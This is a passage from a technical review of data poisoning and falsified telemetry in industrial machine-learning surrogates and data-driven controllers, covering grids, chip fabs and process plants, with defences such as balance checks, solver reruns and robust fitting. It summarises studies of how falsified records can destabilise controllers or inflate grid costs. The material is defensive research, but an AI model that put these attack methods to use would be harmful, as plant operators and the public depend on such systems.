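Much of the research on how forecast errors affect decisions concerns falsified inputs rather than poisoned training data. *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019) used real load data on simulated grids of 14 and 118 buses. Shifting the forecasting model's temperature input by a few degrees was enough to cause costly or damaging operating decisions. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Load Forecasting* (2025) extends the concern to the period after a blackout, when operators use forecasts to plan which customers to reconnect.

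A poisoned model could lead to the same bad decisions and would be harder for staff to notice. *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (2026), which studied price forecasts that guide when flexible customers use electricity, found that large changes to the inputs were comparatively easy for a person to spot. The inputs to a poisoned model would look normal because the error would be in its parameters.

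Research on poisoning itself remains limited. *Data Poisoning* (2024), a review of poisoning threats to power grids, found only "a bit of research" on poisoning tools used to operate the grid, and more on poisoning security tools such as electricity theft detectors.

### Controllers designed from recorded data

A controller sets a plant's inputs, such as how far a valve opens or how much heat is applied. Engineers traditionally build a mathematical model of the plant and use it to design the controller. In direct data-driven control, they vary the plant's inputs in an experiment, record the response and calculate the controller from that record without building a model.

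The theory usually assumes a linear plant:

$$x(k+1) = A\,x(k) + B\,u(k)$$

Here $x(k)$ describes the plant's condition at step $k$, such as its temperatures and pressures relative to their targets, and $u(k)$ is the control action. The matrices $A$ and $B$ describe how the plant behaves. If the controller applies $u(k) = K\,x(k)$, the plant follows $x(k+1) = (A + BK)\,x(k)$. The system is stable if every eigenvalue of $A + BK$ has a magnitude below 1, because any disturbance then dies away.

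The engineer never learns $A$ and $B$, so the design method looks for a $K$ that stabilizes the plant described by the record. If the record is false, it describes a plant with different matrices, $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$. The method can then correctly guarantee that $\tilde A + \tilde B K$ is stable even though $A + BK$ is not.

An accidental error can have this effect. Suppose each extra unit of heating raises an oven's temperature by 1 °C, and the oven otherwise holds its temperature. A mistake in the script that exports the experimental data multiplies every temperature change by 0.4, so a unit of heating appears to produce a rise of only 0.4 °C. A controller designed from the exported data then applies 2.5 times too much correction. The table shows what happens when the oven starts 10 °C too hot and its live thermometer is accurate.

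| Step | Deviation predicted from the record | Actual deviation | Actual deviation if the controller corrects only half the error at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10 °C | +10 °C | +10 °C |
| 1 | 0 °C | −15 °C | −2.5 °C |
| 2 | 0 °C | +22.5 °C | +0.6 °C |
| 3 | 0 °C | −33.8 °C | −0.2 °C |

The cautious controller tolerates the same mistake, which is one reason engineers often accept a slower response for a margin of safety. Small errors matter much less. If the recorded changes were only 5% too small, even the aggressive controller would bring the oven within about half a degree of its target after one step.

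The oven becomes unstable because the record and the live thermometer don't match. If the thermometer had the same fault as the record, it would show a deviation of 4 °C, and the controller would cut the heating by 10 units, which is the correct amount. A badly scaled meter can therefore be harmless to stability until someone repairs it, and then the controller needs redesigning.

### Two studies of deliberately falsified experiments

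Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods*, simulated a linear plant with one input and one output, and carefully falsified records destabilized up to 88.9% of 512 systems. Random noise did little harm, and almost no system became unstable when the attack left the recorded inputs intact. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis*, proved that, under their assumptions, a record can be falsified so that every linear controller that is stable on it destabilizes the real plant. They confirmed this in a simulated chemical reactor.

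The proof is a serious warning against trusting a stability guarantee calculated from unchecked data, but it depends on conditions that many plants do not meet.

The oven's swings grow endlessly in the simulation because its equations are linear. Real plants are only approximately linear, and usually only near their normal operating point. When a real oven's swings grow large enough, the heater reaches full power or switches off, and a safety system may shut the oven down. An unstable controller could still ruin a batch or wear out equipment.

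Digge and colleagues also assume that sensors measure every variable that describes the plant's condition. Their simulated reactor had four such variables. Many process plants cannot measure all of theirs, which is why they use soft sensors. Russo and Proutiere did not need full measurement for their main result, but their plant was simpler.

Both studies assume that someone can read and alter the experimental data before the engineer uses them. This is a strong but not absurd assumption, since data historians and shared folders often have many users. The reactor record was only 15 time steps long, so it would be easy to keep a second copy under separate control or repeat the experiment. The falsified readings also moved far from the true ones within a few steps. Digge and colleagues say these readings are difficult to detect because they are consistent with some linear plant, but a check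 against the temperatures and pressures that the reactor can physically reach might still catch them. The researchers think smaller changes might be enough for an attack in some cases, so a range check would not be sufficient protection.

The two studies seem to disagree about how much the recorded inputs matter. Russo and Proutiere conclude that strictly checking the input data could reduce the damage, while Digge and colleagues' result requires no change to the inputs. They probably differ because Russo and Proutiere limited how much the recorded data could be changed. Checking the inputs is still worthwhile and should be easy, since the engineers chose them and can keep their own list, but it does not protect the measured response.

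Neither simulation includes a supervised trial of the finished controller. An engineer who tested the oven controller with a small disturbance, ready to switch it off, would see the problem by the second or third step. Digge and colleagues also point out that the traditional modelling stage gives engineers a chance to find inconsistent data. Engineers who design a controller directly from data could still fit a rough physical model as a check. If the model implied that one unit of heating had less than half the effect that the oven's heat capacity allows, they would probably check the export script.

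### Virtual metrology in chip factories

Factories can feed virtual metrology estimates into run-to-run control, which adjusts a machine's settings between wafers. If the model's estimates of a feature's width are 2 nanometres too high, the control system will correct for an error that does not exist. The features will come out 2 nanometres too narrow, but the model's estimates will match the target.

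Physical measurements limit the damage. If a factory measured one wafer in 25, up to 24 faulty wafers could pass before a measurement exposed the error, plus any that the factory processed while waiting for the result. A miscalibrated measuring tool would be worse, because it would supply false training labels and also confirm the model's false estimates, as the drifting meter did for the surrogate fitted to its readings.

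Factories cannot avoid contamination by freezing a good model. Choi and colleagues tested this on two real etching datasets of 899 and 5,798 wafers. They trained each model on the earliest quarter and kept the latest 60% for a final test. They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always guessing the average, and negative for a worse one.

| Model | $R^2$, smaller dataset | $R^2$, larger dataset |
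|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear model | −0.60 | −0.61 |
| Fixed Transformer (a neural network for sequences) | −0.60 | 0.04 |
| Linear model refitted to recent wafers | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| Choi and colleagues' model, with small corrections after each wafer | 0.96 | 0.21 |

The models that were not updated failed as equipment and conditions changed. Updating helped considerably on the smaller dataset, but even the best model explained only about a fifth of the variation in the larger one. With prediction errors that large, a moderate bias from bad data would be hard to detect.

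One part of Choi and colleagues' model responds to sudden shifts by adding half of each new prediction error to a running correction. On its own, this part would absorb half of the error in a single wrong measurement. Each correct measurement after that would halve what remained, leaving less than 2% of the error after five. In a factory that measured only one wafer in 25, those five measurements would span 125 wafers. False records in the main model's training data would have a longer-lasting effect, because the main model never updates.

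Each record matters more in a small dataset. The production model in *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* relied on about fourteen fabrication runs, so one mislabelled run would make up about 7% of its data.

Fault classification models learn to recognize machine faults from past examples that engineers have labelled. Staff use the result to decide whether to stop the machine, hold the wafers or replace a part. If technicians often recorded a leaking valve as a worn pump, maintenance staff might work on the wrong part while the leak continued. If they recorded leaks as normal operation, the machine might keep running and spoil more wafers. The water-plant comparison of eleven detectors is probably the closest evidence on the second problem, but a water plant is a rough guide to a chip factory.

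### Thin public evidence on poisoned chip-making data

No published experiment appears to have tested poisoned data in virtual metrology, probably in part because of confidentiality. Choi and colleagues could release only anonymized features, not the original sensor signals, and many studies withhold the machine settings. Independent researchers therefore have little realistic data, and the lack of published failures is weak evidence of what happens inside factories.

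The closest experiment is in chip design, where *Bias Busters* (2020) studied neural networks that detect hotspots, parts of a circuit layout that are likely to print badly on the wafer. Poisoned training examples can make such a network miss certain hotspots. Adding about 50 altered copies of each training layout largely worked as a defence. Each result came from a single training run, so the exact number may not hold elsewhere.

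It is also unclear whether the defence would transfer to telemetry. An engineer can alter a layout and use a simulation to check whether it would still print badly. Altering a machine's pressure and gas readings is riskier, because engineers may not know what etch depth the new combination would have produced.

### Distorting data to mislead outsiders

Some plant owners may have a reason to falsify their own data. An intruder who records a plant's signals can build a model of the plant and use it to hide later interference. In *Gradient-Based Defensive Poisoning Against System Identification Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, Fernandes, Cecílio and colleagues (2026) propose that defenders add small, calculated distortions to the signals so that the intruder's model is wrong.

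In tests on a simulated electric motor, the worst error of a neural network trained on the distorted signals was typically about twice that of one trained on signals with the same amount of random noise. The same distortions, without any adjustment, also worked against a different modelling method, for which the worst error was typically about nine times that with random noise.

Fernandes and colleagues intend the technique for honeynets, which are decoy systems built to attract intruders, and not for working plants, where the distortion could affect the physical process. This restriction also protects the owner's data. If a working plant distorted its telemetry before the historian stored it, the owner's forecasting models, soft sensors and anomaly detectors would train on the distorted data. The technique also worked against a second modelling method, which suggests that the owner's models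 would not be safe just because they differed from the intruder's.

An owner could keep an undistorted copy for training, but an intruder who found it would have everything the distortion was meant to hide. Mixing up the two copies would contaminate the next refit, and engineers investigating an incident would have to work out which changes their own company had made. A plant that reports emissions or safety data would also have to keep distorted values from reaching a regulator.

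A realistic decoy produces realistic telemetry. If the security team stores the decoy's recordings in the same place as the plant's, a data scientist could later include them in a training window by mistake. Keeping decoy data in a separate, clearly labelled archive would prevent this with little effort.

The evidence that the method works is also preliminary. In the tests, the defender and the intruder used the same type of network and training procedure. Fernandes and colleagues add that an intruder might find the distortions by averaging many similar episodes. They did not test whether a misled intruder would be easier to catch.

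## Surrogates trained on physics simulations

Surrogates trained on physics simulations learn from solved cases rather than sensor readings, so a drifting meter or a mislabelled telemetry archive can't affect their training. Errors can still enter through the solver's settings, the files of solved cases and, once the model is in service, the readings it receives.

### From solver runs to a fast model

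Engineers build these surrogates mainly for speed. On a power grid, a power-flow solver calculates the voltages and flows for a given pattern of generation and demand. An optimal power flow solver also searches for the cheapest generator outputs that meet demand without overloading anything. Both usually work by repeated approximation, which is slow when planners want to check many thousands of scenarios.

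Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, describe how a team from IBM, Hydro-Québec and several universities made a grid surrogate. Their software starts with a description of the grid and a typical load $p_i$ at each bus $i$. For each hour $t$ it generates a new load:

$$\tilde p_{i,t} = p_i \, r_t \, \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $r_t$ follows a real demand curve, such as the Texas grid's hourly load in 2025, and $\varepsilon_{i,t}$ is a random factor centred on 1. The software also takes lines and generators out of service and varies generation costs. A conventional solver then solves each scenario, and the team fits a neural network to the solutions. Solving about 200,000 optimal power flow cases took 46 processor-core hours for a 118-bus grid and about 3,600 for one with 10,000 buses.

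The finished model replaces the repeated approximation with a single pass through the neural network. On grids of 2,000 and 10,000 buses, the smallest version solved batches of power-flow cases 28 to 29 times faster than a conventional solver. On grids of up to 500 buses, it was at most about twice as fast, and Puech and colleagues recommend the conventional solver for those grids. The model is less accurate than the conventional solver. In its solutions for the two largest grids, the power entering and leaving a bus differed by about 1 MW on average, whereas the conventional solver's mismatch was negligible.

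Even this process takes in some telemetry, through the demand curve. A false curve would change which scenarios the solver works on, so the model might, for example, train on too few cases of very high demand, but the solver's answer to each scenario would still be correct. Developers often have little real demand data to vary. According to *Constraint-Informed Active Learning for End-to-End ACOPF Optimization Proxies* (2025), most public datasets provide only one fixed load pattern.

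The solver also leaves gaps in the training data. For one 2,000-bus grid, Puech and colleagues generated 200,000 scenarios, and the solver found solutions for 176,415. Conventional solvers are less reliable near the limit of what a grid can carry, so the missing cases are probably not a random sample. The surrogate is also least accurate near that limit, where its average power mismatch on a 118-bus grid was about 80 times larger than in ordinary cases.

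### Building the equations into the model

A surrogate fitted only to examples can give physically impossible answers. *Physics-Informed Neural Network Digital Twin for Dynamic Tray-Wise Modeling of Distillation Columns* (2026) notes that purely data-driven models are not guaranteed to obey thermodynamics outside their training conditions. Engineers therefore often build known equations into the model.

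Suppose a pipe carries 100 tonnes an hour to a junction, where 70 tonnes go one way and 30 the other. A neural network predicts 62 and 44, which total 106 and so violate conservation of mass.

The most common remedy is a **penalty** during training. The developer adds a second term to the error that the network minimizes:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Big( \lVert y_i - f_\theta(x_i) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert g(f_\theta(x_i)) \rVert^2 \Big)$$

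Here $g$ is how much a prediction violates the equations (6 tonnes for the pipe), and $\lambda$ sets how much that matters compared with matching the examples. Developers call the result a physics-informed neural network. Training pushes the violation towards zero, but *Learning with Embedded Linear Equality Constraints via Variational Bayesian Inference* (2026) points out that nothing guarantees the equations will hold everywhere. $\lambda$ also needs careful tuning, according to *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025).

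A **repair step** adjusts the network's answer afterwards. If the network predicts flows of 62 and 44 that must add up to 100, the software subtracts 3 from each to get 59 and 41, the closest pair that does. With hundreds of equations and limits, the adjustment may take many small steps, and it can stop before the answer satisfies them all.

A **hard constraint** prevents the model from giving an answer that breaks the equations. The simplest kind works by predicting one flow and calculating the other, so if the flows must total 100, a prediction of 62 for one gives 38 for the other. *PL-KKT-hPINN* (2026), which concerns models of chemical processes, describes a fixed final layer that moves every answer to the nearest one that satisfies the equations. This can take more computing, but hard constraints can help prevent overfitting when there are few training examples.

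Both corrected answers balance exactly but are still wrong, because the true split is 70 and 30. An answer can pass a consistency check and be incorrect, just as false meter readings can agree with one another. Enforcing one rule exactly can also lead a model to break another. Puech and colleagues' model calculates some generator outputs from the power-balance equations, so those equations hold exactly at the buses concerned, but the calculated outputs sometimes slightly exceed what the generators can supply.

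### Three grid models trained on altered data

Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, compared the three designs on poisoned data. Each model learned to imitate a solver for optimal power flow from the same 200 solved cases, which used the linear DC model of a 200-bus grid. Agah and colleagues then changed values in the training data by up to 75% and retrained the models.

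One measure was the cost gap, which is the difference between the cost of the model's plan and the lowest possible cost, divided by the lowest possible cost. Another was the average distance from each plan to the nearest plan within the grid's limits.

| Design | Cost gap, sound data | Cost gap, altered data | Distance outside limits, sound data | Distance outside limits, altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
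| Penalty | 0.114 | 2.204 | 0.06 | 29.95 |
| Repair step | 0.017 | 2.773 | 0.10 | 33.26 |
| Hard constraint | 0.038 | 0.110 | 0 | 0 |

A gap of 0.114 means a plan costs about 11% more than it should, and a gap of 2.204 means it costs more than three times as much as it should. The repair model was the best of the three on sound data but the worst on altered data. It took only ten correction steps, and Agah and colleagues think more steps might have brought its plans within the limits, but this would have taken longer and perhaps made the plans more expensive.

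Only the hard-constraint model stayed within the grid's limits. Enforcing those limits probably also explains much of its cost advantage. Because its plans must match demand exactly, it can waste money only by using expensive generators in place of cheap ones. A model without that restriction can also order power that nobody will use, and the alterations in this study were meant to make the models overestimate how much generation the grid needed.

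The conditions were close to a worst case. The study assumed an attacker with wide knowledge of the training data and a rough idea of the model's structure, and it tested very large changes of up to 75%. Agah and colleagues accept that operators would notice a value that had doubled or fallen to zero, but judge 75% hard to detect because most of the values in their dataset were very small. On a real grid, loads at a quarter of their usual level would probably attract attention. The 200 training cases were also few compared with the 200,000 or so that Puech and colleagues generated for each grid. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that hard constraints limit the damage from heavy falsification, but weak evidence of how much harm a smaller, more plausible change would do.

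The hard-constraint model's errors might also be the most difficult to notice. An operator would reject a plan to generate far more power than the grid needed, but a plan that met demand, overloaded nothing and cost 11% too much would look normal. On a grid whose cheapest plan costs $1 million a day, the waste would rise from about $38,000 a day to about $110,000, and someone would have to compare the model with a conventional solver to find out why.

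### Rerunning the solver

Each training record pairs a scenario with the solver's answer, so an engineer who doubts a record can solve the scenario again and compare the results. This is the main advantage of training on simulations rather than telemetry, since nobody can measure last year's gas flow again.

Checking a sample is cheap. If a share $f$ of the records is false, the chance that a random sample of $k$ records includes at least one of them is

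$$1 - (1-f)^k$$

If 5% of the records are false, a sample of 60 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Puech and colleagues' figures imply about 20 seconds of processor-core time per optimal power flow case on a 2,000-bus grid, so checking all 60 would take about 20 minutes on one core. Training data altered as heavily as in Agah and colleagues' experiment would probably fail within the first few records.

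The check is most useful soon after the solved cases move from the solver to the training software, a transfer that Agah and colleagues identify as a weak point. It also suits datasets that many teams share, such as the standard collections of solved grid problems that Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025) released in *PGLearn* so that researchers could compare methods fairly. Puech and colleagues report that generating those data took 1,245 processor-core days, so few users will repeat all the work. An error in a shared file could spread to many models, but any user can test a sample of the file.

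Rerunning the solver doesn't help if its settings are wrong, because it repeats the mistake. McShannon and Dietrich (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, studied this problem in networks that learn directly from the equations, without solved examples. In one test, the network calculated how a fluid circulates in a box with a moving lid. The flow depends on the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's momentum with its viscosity. McShannon and Dietrich trained some networks with a value of 800 instead of the intended 400. The average training error was lower with the wrong value (0.0071) than with the right one (0.0088), but the flows differed by 71%.

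The training error looked good because it measured how well the network satisfied the equations it was given, and those equations were wrong. A typing mistake or an outdated settings file would have the same effect without an attacker.

The harm varied widely. In a simpler test equation, tripling the viscosity changed the solution by only 8%. Some of the differences in the box test were probably ordinary variation between training runs, because at a lower Reynolds number a 5% mistake changed the flow more than a 10% mistake did.

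McShannon and Dietrich found a check that requires no retraining. They calculated how well a trained network's solution satisfied the equations at 31 values of the Reynolds number. Networks trained at a Reynolds number of 150 but labelled as 100 fitted the equations best at values between 145 and 155, while correctly labelled ones fitted best between 100 and 105. An engineer has to know which constant to suspect. The check also identifies only the value used in training, so it would miss a mistake that appeared in both the settings and the documentation.

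Attackers can also target the solver software. SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes malware, with components from 2005, that altered the results of engineering simulation software. According to the report, verifying the calculations on a separate system would have exposed the malware, provided it had not reached that system too. An engineer checking important training data should rerun a sample of the simulations on a different computer, preferably with different software.

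### False readings after training

Clean training data don't protect a surrogate from false inputs in service. In *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins*, Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial changes to under 1% of inputs raised the error of nuclear heat-transfer surrogates from about 1.5% to between 37% and 63%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. These attacks falsified the surrogates' inputs rather than poisoning their training data.

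Roy, Chakraborty and Alam (2026) explain in *Beyond Uniform Sampling* that a small change to the input of a well-behaved physical problem produces only a small change in the true solution. If such a change makes the surrogate's answer jump but not the solver's, the surrogate is at fault. Operators can't run the solver for every prediction, but they could run it for predictions that would lead to an expensive or dangerous decision. This would expose a surrogate that exaggerates a small error, but not a badly wrong reading, because the solver would use the same reading.

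The solver can also help make the surrogate more robust. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* trained a model on extra cases in the regions where it performed badly, using the solver's answers, and added a filter that compresses each input before the model uses it. With the same number of simulations (600), the error fell from 12.15% to 0.83% on altered inputs and from 3.27% to 1.21% on ordinary inputs. However, the test used a simple one-dimensional equation, and a reactor component may be much harder. This method usually won't work for a surrogate trained on telemetry, because nobody knows what the plant would have done under the altered conditions.

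### The two kinds of surrogate compared

| | Telemetry-trained surrogate | Physics-emulating surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Source of training data | Archived sensor readings, often with laboratory or other measured results | Solver or simulation results for scenarios that engineers generate |
| Who can alter the data | Technicians, control engineers, database administrators, vendors, data scientists, and intruders who reach any of their systems | The modelling team, publishers of shared datasets, and anyone else with access to the files, settings or solver |
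| Whether anyone can recompute a trusted reference | Usually not, unless an independent instrument recorded the same quantity at the time | Yes, by solving the scenario again, if the equations and settings are right |
| Exposure to drift | Refitting can absorb a faulty meter's error, and without refitting the model falls behind changes in the plant | Sensor drift can't enter the training data, but the simulation falls behind as equipment ages |
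| Exposure at use | False readings can produce false predictions | The same if the model takes live readings, but much less if planners use it only for hypothetical cases |

Physics-emulating surrogates have the clearer advantage in the third row. Their training data come from fewer places than a plant's telemetry does, and engineers can test any record. But a company can only use these surrogates where it has good equations. No solver can calculate how much electricity a neighbourhood will use tomorrow, so Alliander has to learn that from meter data. Soft sensors exist partly because many processes are too complicated or too poorly measured to simulate accurately.

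### Hybrids calibrated on telemetry

A simulation never matches a particular plant exactly, so engineers train many surrogates on simulations first and then adjust them with a smaller set of real readings.

In *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting*, Almukhametov, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate model on simulations of a heat-transfer test facility used in reactor research. The model forecasts temperatures throughout the system, including places with no sensor. On simulated data, its average error at those places was 0.91 °C after one minute and 2.18 °C after five. They then adapted it to the real facility with only 30 recorded sequences.

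Calibrating on only 30 real sequences is practical because experiments are expensive, but it also gives each recording a lot of influence. One bad sequence would make up more than 3% of the calibration data, no matter how many simulations the model was trained on first. If a thermometer read 2 °C too high throughout the 30 sequences, calibration could build that error into the model, and there would be no readings from the unmeasured places to check its predictions against.

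Puech and colleagues' results also show that relatively few cases can change a model substantially. They trained one version on 900,000 simulated scenarios from other grids, and its average mismatch on the 118-bus grid was 11.07 MW. Fine-tuning on 1,000 cases from that grid reduced the mismatch to below 2.30 MW, the figure for the simple DC approximation. Those cases were simulated and presumably correct, but false ones might change a model just as much.

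The same team adapted its model to Hydro-Québec's real transmission network, using half-hourly snapshots from 2024 that the company's state estimator had produced from SCADA measurements. The team checked that each snapshot gave a working power-flow solution. State estimation and this check remove many ordinary faults, but they would not remove false readings that describe a physically possible state of the grid, so a hybrid trained on such snapshots is exposed to the same false data that the residual test misses.

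Developers have to decide how far to trust the simulation and how far to trust the readings. Return to the surrogate that had correctly learned $y = 2x$ before its meter began to read $1.9x$. Suppose a calibration minimizes the squared distance from the readings plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the simulation's slope of 2. The fitted slope is

$$\hat m = \frac{1.9 + 2\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

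| Weight on the simulation ($\lambda$) | Fitted slope | Error if the meter is faulty (true slope 2.00) | Error if the equipment has aged (true slope 1.90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 5.0% low | none |
| 0.25 | 1.92 | 4.0% low | 1.1% high |
| 1 | 1.95 | 2.5% low | 2.6% high |
| 4 | 1.98 | 1.0% low | 4.2% high |

No weight is right in both cases, so adding a simulation doesn't solve the retraining dilemma. But engineers can infer from a large gap between the readings and the simulation that one of them is wrong, and an independent heat or mass balance may then show which.

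More data from the same source won't solve it either. *Bias-Aware Adjoint Calibration and Optimal Control of Stochastic Multiscale Bioprocess Digital Twins* (2026), which covers models of biological manufacturing, notes that approximations in a simulation can leave a bias in its calibrated parameters that persists as the sample grows. That bias comes from the model rather than the sensors, but a constant meter error would persist in the same way, and extra readings would make engineers more confident in the wrong value.

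Enforcing the equations as strictly as possible, as Agah and colleagues' results might suggest, is good advice when the readings are wrong and the equations are right. But the readings can also be right and the equations wrong, because a transmission line's resistance changes with temperature while the operator's records give a fixed value. Puech and colleagues simulated this on grids of 14 to 118 buses, comparing a conventional state estimator with their neural model, which treats the equations as guidance. As the line data became less accurate, the conventional estimator more often rejected sound readings or failed to reach an answer, while the neural model coped better. In some other tests on the larger grids, the neural model was less accurate than the conventional estimator, so it is not a general replacement.

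Strict enforcement therefore suits rules that do not depend on the condition of the equipment, such as conservation of mass or energy. A penalty is safer for relationships whose constants, such as a line's resistance or a heat exchanger's efficiency, change.

Developers can also keep a copy of the model from before calibration and compare the two versions. Almukhametov and colleagues found that their model had learned a relationship between flow and heat transfer that agreed with established engineering formulas, which is reassuring because an engineer can check the relationship's physical meaning. If calibration on three months of readings lowered a heat exchanger's estimated efficiency by 20%, a technician could inspect the exchanger for fouling before anyone put the new version into service.

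## Detecting falsified or contaminated telemetry

Engineers can check simulation data by rerunning the solver, but they can't recreate a plant's past conditions, so they have to test telemetry indirectly. They can run these tests as readings arrive or in bulk before each refit of the surrogate.

Take a water tank with a cross-section of 10 square metres. Meters show 5 cubic metres an hour flowing in and 3 flowing out, so the volume should rise by 2 cubic metres an hour and the level by 20 cm.

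### Range and rate checks

The simplest test compares each reading with the limits of the equipment. If a tank is 3 metres tall, a level of 4 metres is wrong. If its pipes can raise the level by at most 50 cm an hour and lower it by at most 30 cm, a jump of 10 cm in one minute is wrong too. Engineers can take these limits from data sheets. The test catches broken wires, lost digits and changes of unit, and a limit on how long a live signal may stay constant also catches frozen meters.

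Range and rate checks miss plausible false readings. For example, they accept a level reading that rises by 5 cm an hour when it should rise by 20 cm. At Texas City, the false level reading stayed within the transmitter's span and fell gradually for nearly two hours, so these checks would probably have accepted it.

### Physical balances

A balance check tests whether several readings make sense together. For the tank, the size of the mismatch is

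$$r = \left| \frac{\Delta V}{\Delta t} - Q_{in} + Q_{out} \right|$$

where $\Delta V/\Delta t$ is the rate at which the volume changes according to the level sensor, and $Q_{in}$ and $Q_{out}$ are the metered flows. If the level sensor implies a rise of only 0.5 cubic metres an hour, $r = |0.5 - 5 + 3| = 1.5$. Either one of the three readings is wrong or water is leaving by a route that no meter covers, such as a leak. The check also needs time, because the tank's level rises by only about 0.06 mm a second. Few level sensors could measure that, so the software has to compare readings taken minutes apart.

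Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, used balances to screen training data for an anomaly detector that plants train together. The plants don't show one another their telemetry, so nobody can inspect the data behind each plant's contribution. The software searched attack-free records for tank balances and for links between a pump or valve and the flow beside it. A batch failed if more than 1% of its rows broke one of these rules.

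The check rejected none of 25 batches of genuine data from two water testbeds and a simulated water network. But on the Singapore testbed, it caught only 12 of 35 recorded attacks with five rules and 20 with nine. In one of the attacks it caught, a level reading fell while the flow meters showed the tank filling, the same contradiction that operators missed at Texas City.

Most of the gaps come from missing instruments. At the second testbed the software found no tank balances, and the check admitted 23.5% of the batches in which the flow figures did not match the tank levels. On a testbed with a boiler and steam turbine, the software found only three weak balances and the check admitted everything. An engineer who knew the turbine might still be able to write a heat balance by hand. Genuine readings in the wrong order also passed, because each stretch was physically correct. False readings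 pass too if they agree with one another, as Xiao and Weng describe for grids.

The experiments also showed that the overall F1 score, the usual measure of a detector, can miss the damage done by false training data. When three of the ten plants trained on false data, the shared detector's detection rate fell by 6.0 to 8.6 percentage points on the attacks that the false data had taught it to accept. Its overall F1 score did not fall, because those attacks were a small part of the test record. Engineers should therefore test a refitted detector on each known type of attack separately. With nine rules, the check prevented about 78% of this kind of loss (95% confidence interval 57% to 97%), even though the simulated adversary knew the rules.

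### Deciding between the readings and the model

A learned model adds a third opinion to the sensors and the balance. The tank can then be in one of four states:

| Rise reported by the sensors (m³/h) | Rise expected by the model (m³/h) | Rise implied by the flows (m³/h) | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | No sign of a fault |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | The readings are wrong, and the model has learned from them |
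| 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | The model is wrong |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | The readings are wrong, but the model has not learned the fault |

*BALLAST* (Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on the second and third rows. BALLAST regularly changes the addresses of devices on a plant's network so that intruders can't map the network. Before each change, a surrogate forecasts whether the disruption would push the plant outside its safe range. The surrogate refits on historian data, so false records could teach it to approve dangerous changes.

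BALLAST's balance rule flags the readings as suspect if the surrogate and the sensors agree but the mass balance fails. Its model rule flags the surrogate as suspect if the balance closes but the surrogate suddenly departs from the sensors. BALLAST attributes a gap between the surrogate and the sensors that develops over weeks to ageing equipment. Neither rule covers the last row of the table, so the plant needs an ordinary anomaly alarm for that case.

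With 10% of its training data falsified, the surrogate approved an action that took the plant outside its safe range in 78.5% of trials without the defence and 12.1% with it. This is a large improvement, but an unsafe approval in about one trial in eight is still too many for a system that acts by itself. The paper reports 100 pass-or-fail trials, which can't produce a rate of 78.5%, so the exact percentages need explaining.

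The balance rule has a tolerance of 0.35 cubic metres an hour. If the inflow meter in the example tank read 5% low, the mismatch would be 0.25, so the rule would miss the kind of fault that slowly corrupts a refitted model. The rule might also flag correct readings. BALLAST calculates the tank's outflow from the pump's rated 1.8 cubic metres an hour, so if wear cut the real flow by a fifth, the mismatch would be 0.36, just above the tolerance. Once the surrogate had been refitted to data from the worn pump, its predictions would match the sensors, and BALLAST would report correct readings as falsified.

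Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues simulated wear by altering the surrogate and leaving the plant unchanged, and they state that the poisoning alarm is untested under real equipment wear. They also say that the surrogate needs refitting once the equipment has drifted by more than about 15%. That is also when engineers would be least sure whether to trust the new data.

The paper lists other limits. All the results come from one water plant, with an emulated network, a simulated process and no industrial hardware. The rules don't cover an adversary who falsifies readings and command logs together so that the balance still closes. Many older sites also lack the sensors the method needs. The team expects the first results from hardware tests with water utilities in early 2027. For now, the two rules are a sensible way to organize a diagnosis, but the 12.1% figure is weak evidence of how they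 would perform in a working plant.

### Independent sensors and independent copies

A second instrument can test a reading that no balance covers. Suppose two flow meters each have random errors of about 1%. Their difference then varies by about 1.4%, and an alarm set at three times that, 4.2%, would rarely go off by chance. If one meter drifted by 5%, about 70% of the paired readings would set off the alarm. A 2% drift would set it off for only about 6% of them, but the average of 100 paired readings would show the drift clearly, as long as the random errors were independent. Comparing two meters doesn't reveal which is wrong, so somebody has to check both or bring in a third.

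The nuclear and grid evidence described earlier suggests that this is the most informative test where available. Its main weakness is that errors can have a shared cause, such as faulty calibration equipment or a common clock signal.

Plants can also compare two copies of the same reading. MITRE's *Detection of Spoof Reporting Message* (2025, updated October 2026) advises watching for values that a program writes to the historian in place of the device's value. The alert depends on which program made the change, so it works even if the new value is plausible. MITRE also recommends checking readings against an independent measurement and looking for signals that are improbably steady while the process is known to be changing.

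Monitoring writes to the historian protects the archive against careless administrators as well as intruders, but it can't detect a value that was already false when it left the controller. Adding a balance check covers that case reasonably well too, because a false value must still agree with readings from the other instruments to pass.

### Fitting that discounts disagreeing records

Robust fitting needs no extra instruments. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, proposed a method called TRIM for linear regression. It fits the model, keeps the $n$ records with the smallest residuals, fits again to those, and repeats until the selection settles. In effect it searches for the parameters and the set of records $I$ that fit together best:

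$$\min_{\theta,\, I:\,|I|=n} \; \sum_{i \in I} \big(y_i - f_\theta(x_i)\big)^2$$

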